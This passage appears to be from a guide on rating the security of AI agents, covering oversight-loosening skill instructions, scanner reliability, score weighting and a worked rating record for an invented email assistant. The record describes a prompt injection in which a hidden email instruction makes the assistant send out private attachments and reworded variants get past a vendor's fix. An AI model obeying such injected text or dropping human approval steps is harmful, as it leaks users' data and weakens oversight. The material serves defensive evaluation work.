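Scanners can also penalise a fix. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested two scanners on instructions that loosen human oversight of an agent. Together they caught about half of these instructions, and only 28% of their flags were correct. In most set-ups, about a quarter of the flags were on instructions that tightened oversight. Adding "ask before sending" in response to an exploit could therefore worsen the rating.

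Agreement among raters doesn't prove accuracy, since they can share a blind spot. *Context Matters* (2026) treats scanner results only as alerts, because there is no reliable set of known malicious skills to check them against. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced that RiskRubric would report how many scanners contributed to each score. That count is useful, but several scanners built on the same language model would provide less independent confirmation than the same number built on different models.

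The other check is how much the result depends on the weights. RiskRubric's update reduces the weight on security from 25% to 20% and replaces reputation with a new category, "excessive agency". Suppose a model scores 40 on security and 90 on everything else, including the new category. Its total rises from 77.5 to 80 under the new weights. If a B starts at 80, the model goes from a C to a B without becoming any safer. A rater who changes the weights should therefore rescore the old evidence and publish the resulting change in score separately.

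### A worked rating record

The table shows how a rater could record all this for the email assistant in Report B. The assistant and its test results are invented. The score shown is AIRQ's attack surface score, which starts at 5.08 because the assistant's ten factors have a weighted sum of 2.54. External data and output processing both start at level 3.

| Date and version | Evidence | Score | Reason for the change |
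|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2026, version 4.1 | Vendor's documentation, no test on record | 5.08 | Starting rating |
| 14 September 2026, version 4.1 | A hidden instruction in an email sent out a private attachment in 60 of 200 tries. A second team succeeded in 27 of 100 | 5.50 | Laboratory demonstration: +1.0 each for external data and output processing |
| 28 September 2026, version 4.2 | The vendor blocked the published wording. The original attack failed in 100 of 100 tries, but new variants worked in 22 of 100 | 5.50 | No change, because rewording the attack gets past the fix |
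| 2 November 2026, version 4.3 | Application code now holds every attachment to an outside address until the user approves it. Testers who knew this got nothing out in 600 tries, though the assistant tried to send the file in 131 | 5.22 | Output processing loses its penalty and falls to level 2 |

The exploit adds 0.28 for external data and 0.14 for output processing. In November, removing the output penalty takes off 0.14, and lowering the factor from level 3 to level 2 takes off another 0.14. AIRQ's published rules don't provide for removing a penalty, so the rater has to state that this step departs from them.

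External data keeps its penalty because the 131 attempts to send the file show that emails can still hijack the assistant. Output processing falls only to level 2 because the fix depends on people reading the approval request, and someone who sends many attachments may start approving requests without reading them. The 600 failed attempts put the theft rate below about 0.5% per try, but only for attacks like the testers' and for users who refuse the request.

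The rater also sets an expiry date of 2 February 2027, or earlier if the vendor replaces the model, adds another way to send data or lets users turn off the approval step. If nobody has retested the assistant by then, the score stays at 5.22 and its label changes to "retest due".
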